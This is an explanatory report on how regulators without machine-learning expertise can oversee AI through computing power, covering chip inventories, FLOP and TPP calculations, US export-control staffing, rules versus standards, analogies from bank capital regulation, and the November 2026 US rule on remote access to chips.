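# Simple metrics for AI compute oversight: what regulators without machine-learning expertise can count, check and enforce

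## What compute oversight involves and who has to carry it out

Compute oversight is the regulation of artificial intelligence through the computing power it depends on. "Compute" covers both the chips a company owns and the calculations it performs with them. A government might require a licence to export AI chips, ask data centres to report how many they hold, or place duties on developers whose models take more than a certain amount of computation to build. In each case, officials use compute as a proxy because it is easier to measure than what worries them, which is usually what an AI system could do if someone misused it or lost control of it. This approach appeals to ordinary agencies because an inspector can count chips without understanding models.

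### Chips, clusters and operations

An AI model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, and nearly all the work of building or using one is multiplication and addition. An AI chip is a data-centre processor that does huge numbers of these calculations in parallel. Nvidia's H100, on sale since 2022, remains the usual reference point, although newer chips are faster. Manufacturers mount the chips in servers, often eight to a server. Operators stack the servers in racks and link them with fast cables into a cluster, so that the chips can work together on one task. The data centre is the building that houses this equipment, with its power supply, cooling and network connections. An H100 draws up to about 700 watts, so 10,000 of them need up to about 7 megawatts before cooling, roughly what several thousand homes use.

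Companies use clusters mainly to train models and to run them. Training builds the model. The chips work through an enormous body of data and adjust the model's parameters a little at each step. A large training run ties up thousands of chips for weeks or months, and the chips have to exchange results constantly. Running a model, which engineers call inference, means using the finished parameters to answer requests. One request occupies only a few chips, though a popular service needs a great many in total. Clusters that serve customers need constant internet traffic, as Heim, Anderljung and colleagues point out in *Computing Power and the Governance of AI*, while training clusters typically read data stored on site. This difference has since shrunk somewhat, because developers now do part of their training by having a model produce answers and reinforcing the good ones, and the chips' activity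 then looks a lot like serving customers. An official can't assume that a busy cluster is training a model.

Two units with nearly the same name cause a good deal of confusion. FLOP counts arithmetic operations performed, a total. FLOP/s is the rate at which hardware can perform them. Kilowatt-hours and kilowatts stand in the same relation. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, give the formula that connects them:

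Compute (FLOP) = peak FLOP/s per chip × utilization × seconds in use × number of chips

Utilization is the share of a chip's peak rate that it achieves over the period. In practice it is well below 100%, because chips spend time waiting for data and for one another. An H100 peaks at about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s in the 16-bit arithmetic common in training. If 10,000 of them run at 40% utilization for 30 days (about 2.6 million seconds), the total is roughly 10²⁵ FLOP. At the same utilization, 2,500 of them would reach that total in 120 days, so an inspector cannot work out the total from the number of chips alone.

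Officials have to check a rate and a total in different ways. A rate is a property of the hardware, so anyone with a data sheet and a count of the chips can work it out at any time. A total builds up over a run, and once the run has finished, the only evidence left is logs, bills and meter readings. Lawmakers have used both. The EU AI Act sets its threshold for the largest models in FLOP, while a 2023 US executive order, since revoked, also covered clusters above a certain rate, as Ansari (2026) recounts in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*. US export rules measure individual chips in their own unit, total processing performance, which is also based on the rate.

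### Why regulators reach for hardware

The case for regulating chips rather than data or algorithms rests mostly on chips being physical objects. Anyone can copy a dataset or a finished model at almost no cost and send it abroad in an afternoon, but a chip is in one place at a time, and a seller can refuse to hand it over. Heim and colleagues call these properties detectability and excludability. They add that compute is quantifiable, because a chip's speed and its connections to other chips are measurable.

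The high price of AI chips also makes oversight easier. They sell for tens of thousands of dollars each, so their owners already keep lists of serial numbers for warranties, insurance and depreciation. When a regulator asks for an inventory, owners can mostly supply records they already have.

The last advantage is that few firms make AI chips. Heim and colleagues describe a supply chain in which a small number of companies, often just one, dominate chip design, fabrication and the manufacture of fabrication equipment. The chain widens quickly further down. Avellar and Grunewald trace Nvidia's sales through a few server builders and a few major distributors to a diffuse network of small resellers around the world. A duty on chip designers therefore applies to a handful of well-staffed companies, but no agency has a full list of the many chip holders that a broader duty would cover.

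None of this is guaranteed to last. Heim and colleagues concede that better algorithms keep reducing the compute needed for a given level of ability, which makes that ability harder to detect through hardware. Ansari argues that the opportunity created by concentrated chip manufacturing is also shrinking.

### The agency that does most of it

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), a mid-sized bureau in the US Commerce Department, has much of the practical experience of policing AI chips. It runs US export controls and has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. It also licenses exports of firearms, fracking equipment and many other goods with possible military uses.

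The BIS unit that writes export rules and reviews licence applications grew from 217 posts to 218 between fiscal 2013 and fiscal 2024, according to GAO's *Export Controls* (2025), a review by the audit office of the US Congress. BIS as a whole grew from 403 funded positions to 585 over the same period, but 104 of the 182 additional posts went to a new office that deals with foreign technology in American supply chains, such as software in connected cars. GAO also found that BIS had no long-term workforce plan and had last attempted a bureau-wide one in 2016.

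Fifty-two of the 585 posts were vacant at the end of fiscal 2024, which left about 533 people. Transport Topics' *AI Chip Export Drive Stalls Inside Commerce Department*, a reprint of a Bloomberg article from April 2026, cites federal personnel data showing a fall of 101 employees, or 19%, since 2024. The two sources are consistent and imply that roughly 430 people remained in spring 2026. The departures included the director responsible for semiconductor licensing and, by insiders' accounts, at least 15 licensing officers. The bureau aimed to bring in 100 new staff by July.

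Licensing slowed over the same period. A July 2026 letter from Senator Elizabeth Warren, published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), put the average processing time at 62 days in 2025, up from 38 in 2023, with about 30,500 licences processed in 2025. Not all of this can be blamed on staffing. One person familiar with the bureau told Bloomberg that a 43-day government shutdown and a 15% drop in applications explained part of the fall in licences processed, and several others said that the bureau's head, Jeffrey Kessler, insisted on being able to review nearly every licence himself.

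BIS may get more money. Congress gave it $235 million for fiscal 2026, and the administration asked for $450 million for fiscal 2027, as Torres (2026) reports in *BIS Budget Request (FY2027)*. The House Appropriations Committee also promised an increase in its *FY27 Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Bill Summary*. The administration's request would take the bureau to 1,077 positions. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS looks to significantly expand enforcement in FY 2027* (2026) lists 290 more enforcement agents, 40 more officers overseas and 38 specialized engineers, who would make licence determinations and testify in criminal cases. Even the expanded bureau would therefore consist largely of investigators and licensing staff, with a small technical staff covering every controlled technology. Very few people would be available to apply a rule that required someone to judge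 a training run.

The overseas officers physically visit foreign buyers. There were 12 in June 2025, according to Axios' *BIS head defends budget hike request* (2025). By July 2026 there were 25, and the 2027 request would bring the number to 65. In testimony to a House committee that month, *FY27 BIS Budget*, Kessler (2026) said the whole enforcement unit had 299 positions and $122 million, and that it "should be orders of magnitude larger". The request would more than double its positions, to 669. Avellar and Grunewald doubt that even the full $450 million would close the gap, so they favour methods that private auditors or exporters can carry out.

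Outdated computer systems are another obstacle. GAO reported in June 2025 that information about licence applications was spread across several classified and unclassified systems, and that reviewers at the Departments of Defense, Energy and State could not readily access all of it. A May 2026 letter, published by the Office of Senator Jim Banks as *Senator Banks Urges BIS to Modernize Technology to Strengthen Export Control Enforcement* (2026), called BIS's core technology "antiquated". Its example was the Chinese company Huawei, which had arranged to obtain millions of chip dies from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC through an intermediary. BIS learned of this only after a private firm that takes chips apart alerted TSMC, which then told the bureau. CyberScoop reported that a bipartisan bill, the BIS IT Modernization Act, would replace the old systems with a single one.

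Rules built on counting depend heavily on software. Under these rules, an agency doesn't need machine-learning specialists, but it does have to match long lists of serial numbers, owners and addresses against one another, which is slow when the records are scattered across databases.

### Four kinds of number

A non-specialist agency could use four kinds of quantity. The documents and instruments below come mainly from Avellar and Grunewald's procedures and Ansari's survey of monitoring methods.

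| Family | What it measures | Where the number comes from | Skill needed to read it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stock | Chips present at a site | Inventory list with serial numbers, rack map, a count on the floor | Matching two lists; finding a serial number on a device |
| Custody | Who held an identified chip, where and when | Export licence, invoice, bill of lading or air waybill, warehouse receiving report | Ordinary customs or freight-audit training |
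| Use | Chip-hours, or FLOP calculated from them | Cluster allocation logs, billing records, utilization readings | Bookkeeping for hours; some engineering judgement for FLOP |
| Electricity | Power drawn and energy consumed | Facility meter, utility bill | Reading a meter is trivial; inferring chips or training from it takes an engineer |

Regulators need separate records for stock, meaning how many chips a site holds now, and custody, meaning where chips have gone. Avellar and Grunewald note that the export filings BIS already holds show the cumulative number of chips a company has shipped to a buyer. The buyer may have resold or scrapped some of them, so an inspector needs a current inventory and a visit to establish how many are in the building today. Even a perfect count of one hall doesn't show where missing chips went, and only the shipping papers can help with that. Both jobs suit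 clerks and inspectors, though checking a paper or a sticker is much easier than establishing that it is genuine.

Cloud companies rent out chips by the hour, so their billing records already show how many chips each customer had and for how long. Ansari rates these records as ready to use for oversight now, although they cover one provider at a time and miss companies that run their own hardware. Adding up chip-hours takes only bookkeeping, but converting them to FLOP is harder because the formula also needs a utilization figure. Where nobody has measured utilization, Avellar and Grunewald suggest assuming a default. The default affects the result considerably, since the same chip-hours yield two-thirds more FLOP at 50% utilization than at 30%. An agency could have an engineer set the default once, in the rule itself, and have clerks do the multiplication.

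Electricity use is difficult almost entirely because of how hard it is to interpret. Sites already meter their power, and a large cluster is hard to hide from the utility that supplies it. But Ansari points out that power data alone can't distinguish AI training from climate simulation or other heavy computing, and that no published study gives the rate of false alarms. Regulators can reasonably question a site because of a power reading, but shouldn't rely on the reading alone to impose a fine.

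Alternatively, each chip could keep a tamper-proof count of its own operations. Ansari cites an estimate that such a meter would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread enough. For now, agencies have to rely on paperwork, visits and ordinary meters.

In capability testing, by contrast, evaluators try to find out directly what a model can do, such as whether it can help someone break into a computer network. This is much closer to what governments care about, but every stage requires specialists. Evaluators have to design tasks that stand in for the real danger, give the model suitable tools and instructions, and then decide whether a failure reflects a limit of the model or a badly run test. Two teams of evaluators can get quite different results from the same model, which shouldn't happen when two clerks count the same hall. AI companies want to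 hire the people who do this work well, usually at salaries the civil service can't match. The UK set up a dedicated body, now called the AI Security Institute, which tests models before release by agreement with their developers. The EU AI Act lets the European Commission, whose AI Office supervises the developers of large general-purpose models, appoint independent experts to carry out evaluations on its behalf.

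## What makes a rule enforceable by non-specialists

Legal scholars have long studied the difference between counting and judging as a distinction between rules and standards. A speed limit of 100 km/h is a rule, while a duty to drive at a reasonable speed is a standard, because a court has to decide afterwards what was reasonable. Compute oversight could use a rule, such as requiring developers to report any training run above 10²⁶ FLOP, or a standard, such as requiring them to take reasonable care that their models don't cause serious harm.

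### Deciding in advance or afterwards

*Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) defines a rule as law whose content is set before people act, and a standard as law whose content is set afterwards. Rules usually cost more to write, since the agency has to study the problem in advance. Standards cost more each time they are used, because a company has to predict what a court will think, or pay a lawyer to do so, and the court then has to investigate from scratch. The choice therefore depends largely on how often the same situation comes up. One careful study at the start is cheaper than thousands of small ones later, but much of the drafting is wasted if the situation is rare and every case is different.

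A fixed rule suits an agency with few experts because the agency can use them once, when it writes the rule. Such a rule works better for chip shipments, which are numerous and look much alike, than for the largest models. Only a few companies train those, and each new model differs from the last.

Kaplow also separates whether a rule is simple from whether it is set in advance. A tax code settles nearly everything in advance, yet people still hire accountants to interpret it. An agency without specialists needs rules that are both simple and set in advance.

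### Three tests for a rule

In *The Optimal Precision of Administrative Rules* (1983), Diver offers three tests of how well an agency has drafted a rule. A rule is transparent if its words have a settled meaning for the people who use them. It is accessible if those people can apply it to a real case without excessive effort. It is congruent if it produces the behaviour the policymaker wanted.

As an example, he drafts three versions of a rule on when airline pilots must retire. Each version has a fairly close equivalent for AI.

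| Diver's rule for pilots | An equivalent for AI | Main strength | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| No one may fly after their sixtieth birthday | No one may run more than 10,000 AI chips at a site without a licence | Anyone can apply it | It stops many safe operators and misses some dangerous ones |
| No one may fly who poses an unreasonable risk of an accident | No one may train a model that poses an unreasonable risk | It is short and close to the aim | Inspectors will disagree about what it means |
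| No one may fly whose age, eyesight, blood pressure, experience and so on fall in the listed combinations | No one may train a model whose chips, FLOP, data and test scores fall in the listed combinations | It is objective and may be accurate | It is slow and difficult to apply |

Drafters can't easily avoid the trade-off. If they exempt healthy sixty-year-olds from the first version, they have to define "healthy", and they face the same three choices again.

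A FLOP threshold is transparent, because everyone agrees on what 10²⁶ means. The developer can look up its own total, but an inspector who doubts that figure has to reconstruct it, which makes the rule much less accessible to the inspector. A chip count does well on both transparency and accessibility but worse on congruence.

Diver suggests testing a rule by giving a sample of its users hypothetical cases and recording how often they agree, how long they take and how often they reach the answer the drafter intended. He considers such experiments expensive and imperfect, but an agency could test a chip rule at little cost by sending several inspectors separately through the same server hall and comparing their answers.

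How much weight each test deserves depends on who enforces the rule and against what. Agencies with large, scattered inspection staffs, such as those for tax and workplace safety, tend towards transparent rules because supervisors can't watch every inspector. Offences that are easy to conceal, such as moving hazardous chemicals unsafely, also call for transparent rules. Licensing usually calls for less transparent rules, since each decision matters a lot and officials are trying to predict what the applicant will do. High-volume licensing, such as for drivers, is an exception. Chip exports have features of both kinds of licensing. One large order may deserve careful judgement, but BIS has a heavy caseload and a shrinking staff.

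### When cheap proof justifies a crude limit

Economists generally prefer taxes to quantity limits, because the people who value an activity most can pay the tax and carry on. *A Reason for Quantity Regulation* (Glaeser and Shleifer, 2001) uses the example of Sunday alcohol sales to explain why governments so often impose limits anyway. Under a special Sunday tax, a shopkeeper can record Sunday's sales as Saturday's, and an inspector has to go through the books to find out. If Sunday sales are illegal, the inspector only has to drive past the shop. Neighbours and competitors can also report illegal sales, which they could hardly do for an unpaid tax.

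The formal argument turns on what an enforcer gains and spends. Call the gain from a conviction A. Proving any violation in court costs c. Finding an unpaid tax costs a further K, while noticing a breach of a quantity limit costs nothing. There are then three cases:

- If A is greater than K + c, enforcers will pursue tax evaders, and the tax is the best policy.
- If A lies between c and K + c, enforcers will pursue only breaches of a quantity limit, and the limit is the best policy available.
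- If A is less than c, nobody enforces anything.

Suppose half the firms in an industry gain 12 each from polluting, the other half gain 2, and each firm that pollutes does 8 of damage. A tax of 8 stops the second group from polluting and leaves an average net benefit of 2 per firm. A ban stops every firm, for a net benefit of zero. With no enforcement, the average gain is 7 and the damage is 8, a net loss of 1 per firm. Suppose also that a conviction is worth 10 to the enforcer, proof costs 4, and finding an unpaid tax costs 9. The enforcer won't spend 13 to gain 10, so the tax goes unenforced and the ban is the better policy, even though it also stops the firms that gain more than the damage they do. If finding an unpaid tax cost only 3, the tax would be better.

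The result holds only if evasion of the finer rule is expensive to detect and letting everyone carry on is worse than stopping everyone. Many people dispute the second condition for AI because they think the benefits of unrestricted development exceed the harm. Glaeser and Shleifer also consider paying enforcers more per conviction, but warn that this encourages them to bring bad cases. They concede that crude limits invite workarounds. When Mexico restricted its banks' foreign borrowing, the banks borrowed through elaborate swap contracts instead.

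A breach of a chip limit is harder to spot than a breach of a ban on Sunday alcohol sales. Anyone in the street can see that a shop is open, but a data centre looks much the same from outside whether it holds 5,000 chips or 50,000. An inspector who is inside with an inventory can easily prove a breach, but discovering it before then may be very difficult. The argument therefore supports a chip limit mainly where other rules, such as a chip registry and a right of entry, have already made the chips easy to count.

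### Regulating results, methods or plans

An agency also has to choose which part of a company's work to regulate. *Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) distinguishes technology rules, which prescribe equipment or procedures, from performance rules, which set a result and leave the method to the company. It focuses mainly on management rules, which require a company to study its own hazards and write a plan for controlling them.

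Performance rules work when the government can measure the result cheaply. Technology rules work when companies are similar and their methods change slowly, so one prescription fits them all. Management rules are most useful when neither condition holds. That seems to be the case for advanced AI, since officials can't readily measure the harm a model might do, and developers change their methods every few months.

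Regulators can sometimes measure an input instead of a result. Coglianese and Lazer give the example of carbon dioxide, where a regulator who knows what a plant burns can calculate its emissions without a detector. This works because chemistry fixes the ratio of fuel burned to carbon dioxide emitted, but there is no such fixed ratio between FLOP and what a model can do. A limit on compute is a good performance rule if the aim is to limit compute, for example in a particular country, and a much weaker one if the aim is safety.

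Numbers are still useful in a management rule. American meat inspectors traditionally looked at carcasses and smelled them, a method known as "poke and sniff", which couldn't reliably detect microbes. Under rules issued in 1996, meat plants have to identify the points where they can control contamination, set a limit at each point and keep records. Government inspectors check the records and can take samples. The federal rules on chemical accidents apply only to sites with more than a specified amount of a listed chemical, and rely on each company's plan to make those sites safe. The EU AI Act uses its FLOP threshold similarly, to identify developers who then have to assess and reduce the risks of their models.

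A rule that requires a plan is hard for non-specialists to enforce because someone has to judge the plan's quality. A clerk can confirm that the plan exists, has the required parts and is signed, but a worthless plan can pass all of those checks. Massachusetts requires a state-authorized planner to certify companies' plans for reducing toxic chemicals, so a trained person at least judges them, but the companies don't have to carry them out.

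### What happened when banks had both kinds of rule

Banking offers an unusually direct test of simple metrics, because regulators calculated a simple and a complex number for the same banks shortly before many of them failed. A bank pays for its loans and other assets mostly with borrowed money. The rest is capital, chiefly shareholders' money, which absorbs losses first. Regulators compare capital with assets in two ways:

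Leverage ratio = capital ÷ total assets

Risk-weighted ratio = capital ÷ sum of (each asset × its risk weight)

A bank with $4 billion of capital and $100 billion of assets has a leverage ratio of 4%. If its assets carry an average risk weight of 25%, its risk-weighted ratio is 16%, which makes the bank look much safer.

Basel I, the first international agreement on bank capital, was 30 pages long in 1988 and had five risk weights. Basel II, in 2004, was 347 pages long and let large banks calculate weights with their own models. The number of calculations for a big bank grew from single figures to several million.

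*The dog and the frisbee* (Haldane and Madouros, 2012), a Bank of England speech, compared leverage ratios and risk-weighted ratios as predictors of bank failure in the financial crisis. The sample was about 100 banks worldwide with more than $100 billion of assets at the end of 2006. Of these, 37 were counted as failures because they went into resolution or needed government intervention. The failed banks' leverage ratios had been 1.2 percentage points lower on average than the surviving banks', a difference significant at the 1% level. Risk-weighted ratios did not differ significantly between the two groups.

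The result reversed for about 8,500 mostly small American banks, of which 442 failed. Among these banks, the risk-weighted ratio predicted failure, but the leverage ratio was not a significant predictor. Haldane and Madouros offer two explanations. American banks already had to meet a minimum leverage ratio, which may have pushed them into riskier assets that only the risk-weighted ratio would reveal. Alternatively, risk weights may work better for small banks, whose risks are easier to estimate.

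To separate the two explanations, they estimated a model of bank failure from five indicators, including capital, earnings and liquidity, and tested it on banks that weren't used to estimate it. When estimated from 100 banks, the model did worse than any single indicator, and worse even than assuming the same failure rate for every bank. With 1,000 banks, it still did worse than liquidity alone. So a complex model can do worse than a simple one even when the banks themselves are simple, if there isn't much data. This doesn't rule out the first explanation.

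Later work mostly supports the finding for large banks. Yang studied 417 bank failures between 2008 and 2012 and found that the leverage ratio predicted failure better for large banks, while both ratios were important for smaller ones. In simulations, Aikman and colleagues found that simple methods are more likely to outperform complex ones when data are limited and extreme losses are relatively common. Catastrophic risks from AI plausibly fit that description, but there is no AI equivalent of the 37 failed banks, so nobody can check whether chip counts or FLOP predict which developers will cause disasters.

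The speech also gives little support for doing without skilled staff. Haldane and Madouros say that simple rules depend heavily on the judgement of whoever chooses and uses them, and they wanted fewer supervisors with much more experience. Choosing the minimum leverage ratio was also hard. Basel III, the agreement reached after the crisis, set it at 3%. Haldane and Madouros calculated that about 4% would have best balanced missed failures against false alarms, and that the largest banks would have needed more than 7% to guard against failure.

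### Why regulators kept both ratios

A minimum leverage ratio requires the same capital for $100 of government bonds as for $100 of speculative loans. The loans pay more, so a bank that is short of capital has a reason to sell the bonds and make the loans. In *The leverage ratio, risk-taking and bank stability*, Acosta Smith, Grill and Lang (2017) use a theoretical model to show that banks constrained by the ratio take more risk, but they conclude that the extra capital should more than make up for it.

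Risk weights give banks an incentive to buy assets whose risk the weights understate. The Congressional Research Service's *Belts and Suspenders* points to mortgage-backed securities, which suffered unexpectedly large losses in the financial crisis, and describes the leverage ratio as a backstop against errors in the weights.

Basel III requires banks to meet both a leverage ratio and a risk-weighted capital ratio. *Leverage and Risk-Weighted Capital Requirements* describes the leverage ratio as a complement to the risk-based rules, intended to limit the damage when measured risk weights fall during a boom. The rule that requires more capital sets each bank's minimum. Take a bank with $100 billion of assets, a 3% leverage minimum and a requirement of 8.5% of risk-weighted assets. The leverage rule requires $3 billion of capital. The risk-based rule requires $1.7 billion if the average risk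 weight is 20%, and $5.95 billion if it is 70%. A bank therefore gains little by gaming one ratio, because it must still meet the other.

Buckmann, Gallego Marquez and colleagues (2021), in *The more the merrier*, tested how well such combinations would have identified the banks that failed. They used 76 large banks and added a third measure, the net stable funding ratio, which compares a bank's dependable funding with what its long-term assets require. Their rule flagged any bank that fell below any of the three minimums. The leverage ratio alone did as well as all three measures together when the target was to catch no more than about 80% of failures. For higher targets, the combination gave fewer false alarms.

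The combination also allowed gentler limits. Catching 85% of failures required a minimum leverage ratio of 5% when used alone, but 4.15% was enough with the other two in place. Buckmann and colleagues found that the leverage ratio predicted failure less well than the risk-weighted ratio in North America, where regulators already enforced a leverage ratio, but better elsewhere. They note that this fits Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure loses its value once it becomes a target, though regional differences in risk could also explain it. Sujit Kapadia worked on this study and the research behind the 2012 speech, so the two are not fully independent.

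Extra rules also have drawbacks. Clerc, Lecarpentier and Pouvelle (2025) studied 54 French banks and found that some pairs of requirements interacted in ways that significantly affected lending growth. Most of these pairs included the leverage ratio. This suggests that compute regulators should probably combine two or three cheap measures that fail in different ways, such as a chip count and an electricity reading, rather than search for a single perfect one.

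### Legibility and Ball's objection to compute thresholds

*Seeing Like a State* (1998), by the political scientist James C. Scott, is the best-known account of what goes wrong when governments rely on simple measures. Scott argues that states make the societies they govern "legible" by replacing local complexity with categories that a distant official can record and compare. Revolutionary France, for example, replaced many local weights and measures with the metric system. France also taxed houses by their doors and windows, which an assessor could count from the street. People then built houses with fewer openings, and Scott blames the tax for lasting damage to rural health.

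Dean Ball, who writes the AI policy newsletter Hyperdimensional, applied the idea to FLOP thresholds in *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective* (2024). He argues that governments surprised by generative AI needed some way to make it legible and settled on training compute. He reads Scott as neutral on whether legibility is good, which understates how critical the book is. His main objection concerns incentives. American law regulates banks more strictly as they grow, and that works tolerably well because banks want to grow. Compute, however, is a cost, so developers would look for ways to use less of it even without regulation, and a threshold gives them another reason to do so.

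Ball thinks this leaves governments with two bad options. If they keep raising the threshold to match the largest models, the rule covers only a few big companies, which he says already take safety seriously, while smaller companies soon reach the same capabilities with less compute. If they leave the threshold unchanged, the rule eventually covers much of the industry. He would drop thresholds as a trigger for regulating models and rely on existing law, voluntary technical standards and better safety testing, but he accepts reporting requirements for the very largest training runs.

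That concession suggests the best reply to Ball, which is that his argument is much weaker against thresholds used to decide whom to examine than against thresholds used to measure danger. If passing 10²⁶ FLOP only requires a developer to file a report and answer questions, wrongly including a harmless model imposes little burden. Agencies also need some way to decide where to send their few evaluators, and the safety testing that Ball prefers requires experts they lack.

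Ball's point about incentives is also weaker for chips than for FLOP. A company that learns to train a model with half the compute may well use the savings to train a bigger one, and Ball says that leading developers aim for massive scale. Such companies want more chips, much as banks want more assets. Rules on custody don't depend on efficiency, because an export official only needs to know where the chips went.

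None of this justifies a threshold that nobody revises. It also doesn't help with a small developer that reaches a dangerous capability below the threshold, and Ball seems to be right about that case.

### Five questions to ask of a metric

These arguments and cases suggest five questions for an agency to ask before it builds a rule on any number.

1. Who can read it? The agency can find out by giving the same site or file to several ordinary inspectors and comparing their answers and the time they took. If only the regulated company's engineers can produce the number, the agency is relying on their word.

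2. What second record confirms it? Under Basel II, banks' risk weights came from their own models. In 2009 the British regulator asked banks how much capital they would hold against the same hypothetical portfolio, so that it could compare them. An inventory of chips is easier to confirm, since the seller has its own invoice, but the invoice is worth little if the same people control both companies.

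3. How large is its error? What matters is the size of the error compared with the distance to the threshold. An estimate of 1.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP that could be wrong by 25% doesn't prove that a developer passed 10²⁶. An estimate of 3 × 10²⁶ with the same error does.

4. How cheaply can someone manipulate it? The comparison is with the cost of obeying the rule. Bricking up a window was cheaper than paying tax on it for years. Moving 10,000 chips to another building is expensive, but dividing them on paper between two subsidiaries may cost only a lawyer's fee.

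5. How closely does it follow the aim? The answer can change with the aim even when the number stays the same. A count of chips follows the aim of keeping them out of a country very closely. It follows the aim of preventing dangerous models only loosely, because the same chips can train a dangerous model or a harmless one.

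## Counting chips in a common unit

Counting chips works well if they are all the same, but most large sites hold several models bought in different years, and the newest may do several times as much work as the oldest. Cerebras makes a processor from a whole silicon wafer, which would count as one chip, the same as an H100. Regulators therefore convert each chip's capacity into a common unit before adding them up. A clerk can do this with a data sheet and a calculator if someone has already decided which figure on the data sheet to use.

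### From a delivery list to a total

Suppose a site has taken delivery of 60 servers with eight H100s each and 20 servers with eight B200s, a newer Nvidia chip. The clerk goes through five steps:

1. Identify the exact model from the part number on the invoice or the device.
2. Look up its rated peak speed and the number format that the speed applies to.
3. Convert the speed into the common unit.
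4. Multiply by the number of chips of that model.
5. Add up the results for all the models.

The unit in US export rules is total processing performance (TPP), which dates from October 2023 and the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). The formula is:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is the chip's peak number of multiply-accumulate operations per second, in trillions. Each operation multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a running total. Data sheets usually count the multiplication and the addition separately, so their figures already include the factor of 2. The bit length is the number of binary digits in each number the chip multiplies, or in the longer one if their lengths differ.

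To calculate a chip's total processing performance (TPP), a clerk finds its speed in trillions of operations per second on the data sheet and multiplies it by the bit length of those operations. An H100 performs about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so its TPP is 989 × 16, or about 15,800. A B200 performs about 2,250 trillion, which gives a TPP of about 36,000.

| Model | Chips | Peak 16-bit rate (trillions per second) | TPP per chip | TPP for all chips |
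|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 480 | 989 | 15,824 | 7,595,520 |
| B200 | 160 | 2,250 | 36,000 | 5,760,000 |
| Total | 640 | | | 13,355,520 |

The formula includes the bit length because shorter numbers are easier to multiply. An H100 performs 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, about twice its 16-bit speed, and 1,979 × 8 gives nearly the same TPP as the 16-bit calculation. A manufacturer therefore can't make an H100 seem less powerful by quoting its speed in a different format.

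The arithmetic is simple, but there are several ways to start from the wrong figure. Nvidia also sells the H100 as a plug-in card that performs only about 756 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so an invoice that lists only "H100" isn't precise enough. Nvidia's data sheets often give speeds "with sparsity", a shortcut that skips half the multiplications when enough of a model's parameters are zero. Sparsity doubles the printed figure, and BIS requires the figure without it. A GB200 board carries two AI chips and an ordinary processor, so 100 GB200s on a delivery list are 200 AI chips. An agency could prevent nearly all of these mistakes by publishing a table of part numbers with the official TPP of each.

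BIS already requires exporters applying for a licence to add up the TPP of every chip and enter the total in a numbered box on the form, according to its instructions as reproduced in August 2026 on CustomsMobile, a customs regulations website. The instructions also encourage applicants to show their working in an accompanying letter. A licensing officer can repeat the calculation in a few minutes.

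The manufacturer supplies the rated speed, but in January 2026 BIS began requiring an outside laboratory to confirm the specifications of chips sold to China. The licensing officer only has to read the laboratory's certificate. According to Pillsbury, a law firm, the testing must take place in the United States, and no company headquartered in China or another listed country may control the laboratory. The laboratory can test a representative sample from each batch rather than every chip.

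### What H100-equivalents add and lose

Dividing the total above, 13 million TPP, by the TPP of one H100 gives 844 H100-equivalents, which is easier to picture. The same conversion lets officials compare stocks of different chips. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, noted that Chinese companies had reportedly ordered more than two million H200s by January 2026, and estimated that they would supply roughly the compute of one AI lab the size of OpenAI. Because the H200 has the same TPP as the H100, the order equals about two million H100-equivalents, or about 880,000 B200s.

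TPP has a legal definition, but "H100-equivalent" doesn't. Analysts may compare chips by TPP, by 16-bit speed or by how fast they run a particular model, and the results can be very different. The H20, which Nvidia designed to fit under earlier US limits, has a TPP of about 2,370, or 0.15 H100-equivalents. Yet the Institute for Progress' *The H20 Problem* puts it 20% ahead of the H100 at inference, which would make it 1.2 H100-equivalents, eight times as many. The difference is mostly due to memory speed. To produce each word of an answer, a chip has to read a large share of the model's parameters from memory, and the H20's memory is slightly faster than the H100's, although its arithmetic is far slower.

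The conversion also hides the number of physical chips. A declaration of 844 H100-equivalents could describe 844 H100s or about 371 B200s, and an on-site inspector has to know which. Regulators are probably better off writing TPP into the law, keeping the original counts of each chip model in their files, and using H100-equivalents only to explain the law to everyone else.

### The remote-access rule of November 2026

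On 19 November 2026, BIS began using TPP to regulate the rental of chips as well as their sale. It had advised companies in 2009 and 2014 that export rules didn't cover providing computing power over the internet, according to Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese company that couldn't buy H100s could therefore legally rent them in Malaysia. The new rule is meant to stop companies from getting around the limits on physical shipments, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). ("Super intelligence" is the US government's current term for AI.) BIS has to enforce the rule, but the same press release credits the drafting to the Treasury Department and the National Security Council.

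Under the US interim final rule on remote access to GPUs, anyone who exports advanced AI chips, re-exports them or transfers them within a foreign country needs a licence if they know the chips will go into a data centre that provides a "significant" volume of compute to certain companies. These are companies that have their headquarters, or whose ultimate parent has its headquarters, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold for "significant" as more than 12,000,000 aggregate total processing performance (TPP).

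| Chip | Approximate TPP | Chips needed to exceed 12,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| H100 | 15,824 | 759 |
| B200 | 36,000 | 334 |
| B300, in Nvidia's rack-sized systems | 60,000 | 201 |

The threshold is equivalent to 95 eight-chip H100 servers, whose chips alone draw up to about half a megawatt. Nvidia sells the B300, a newer chip than the B200, in racks of 72, and three full racks are enough to exceed the threshold.

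The economist Alicia Garcia Herrero (2026), in *ASEAN data center boom hit by US chip controls*, thinks the threshold is so low that it covers almost any AI data centre. That is fair if she means sites filled mostly by Chinese tenants, which are common in Southeast Asia. However, Wiley Rein and Morrison Foerster describe the rule as counting the compute that listed-country companies receive, not the size of the building. A site with 10,000 H100s that rents 500 of them to one Chinese customer, and none to any other, stays below the threshold.

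A separate part of the rule requires no calculation. Exporters now need a licence to send even one advanced AI chip to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil. Companies with American headquarters or an American ultimate parent are exempt if the exporter files certain reports. An official checking a shipment under this part has to establish the type of chip, the destination and who owns the buyer.

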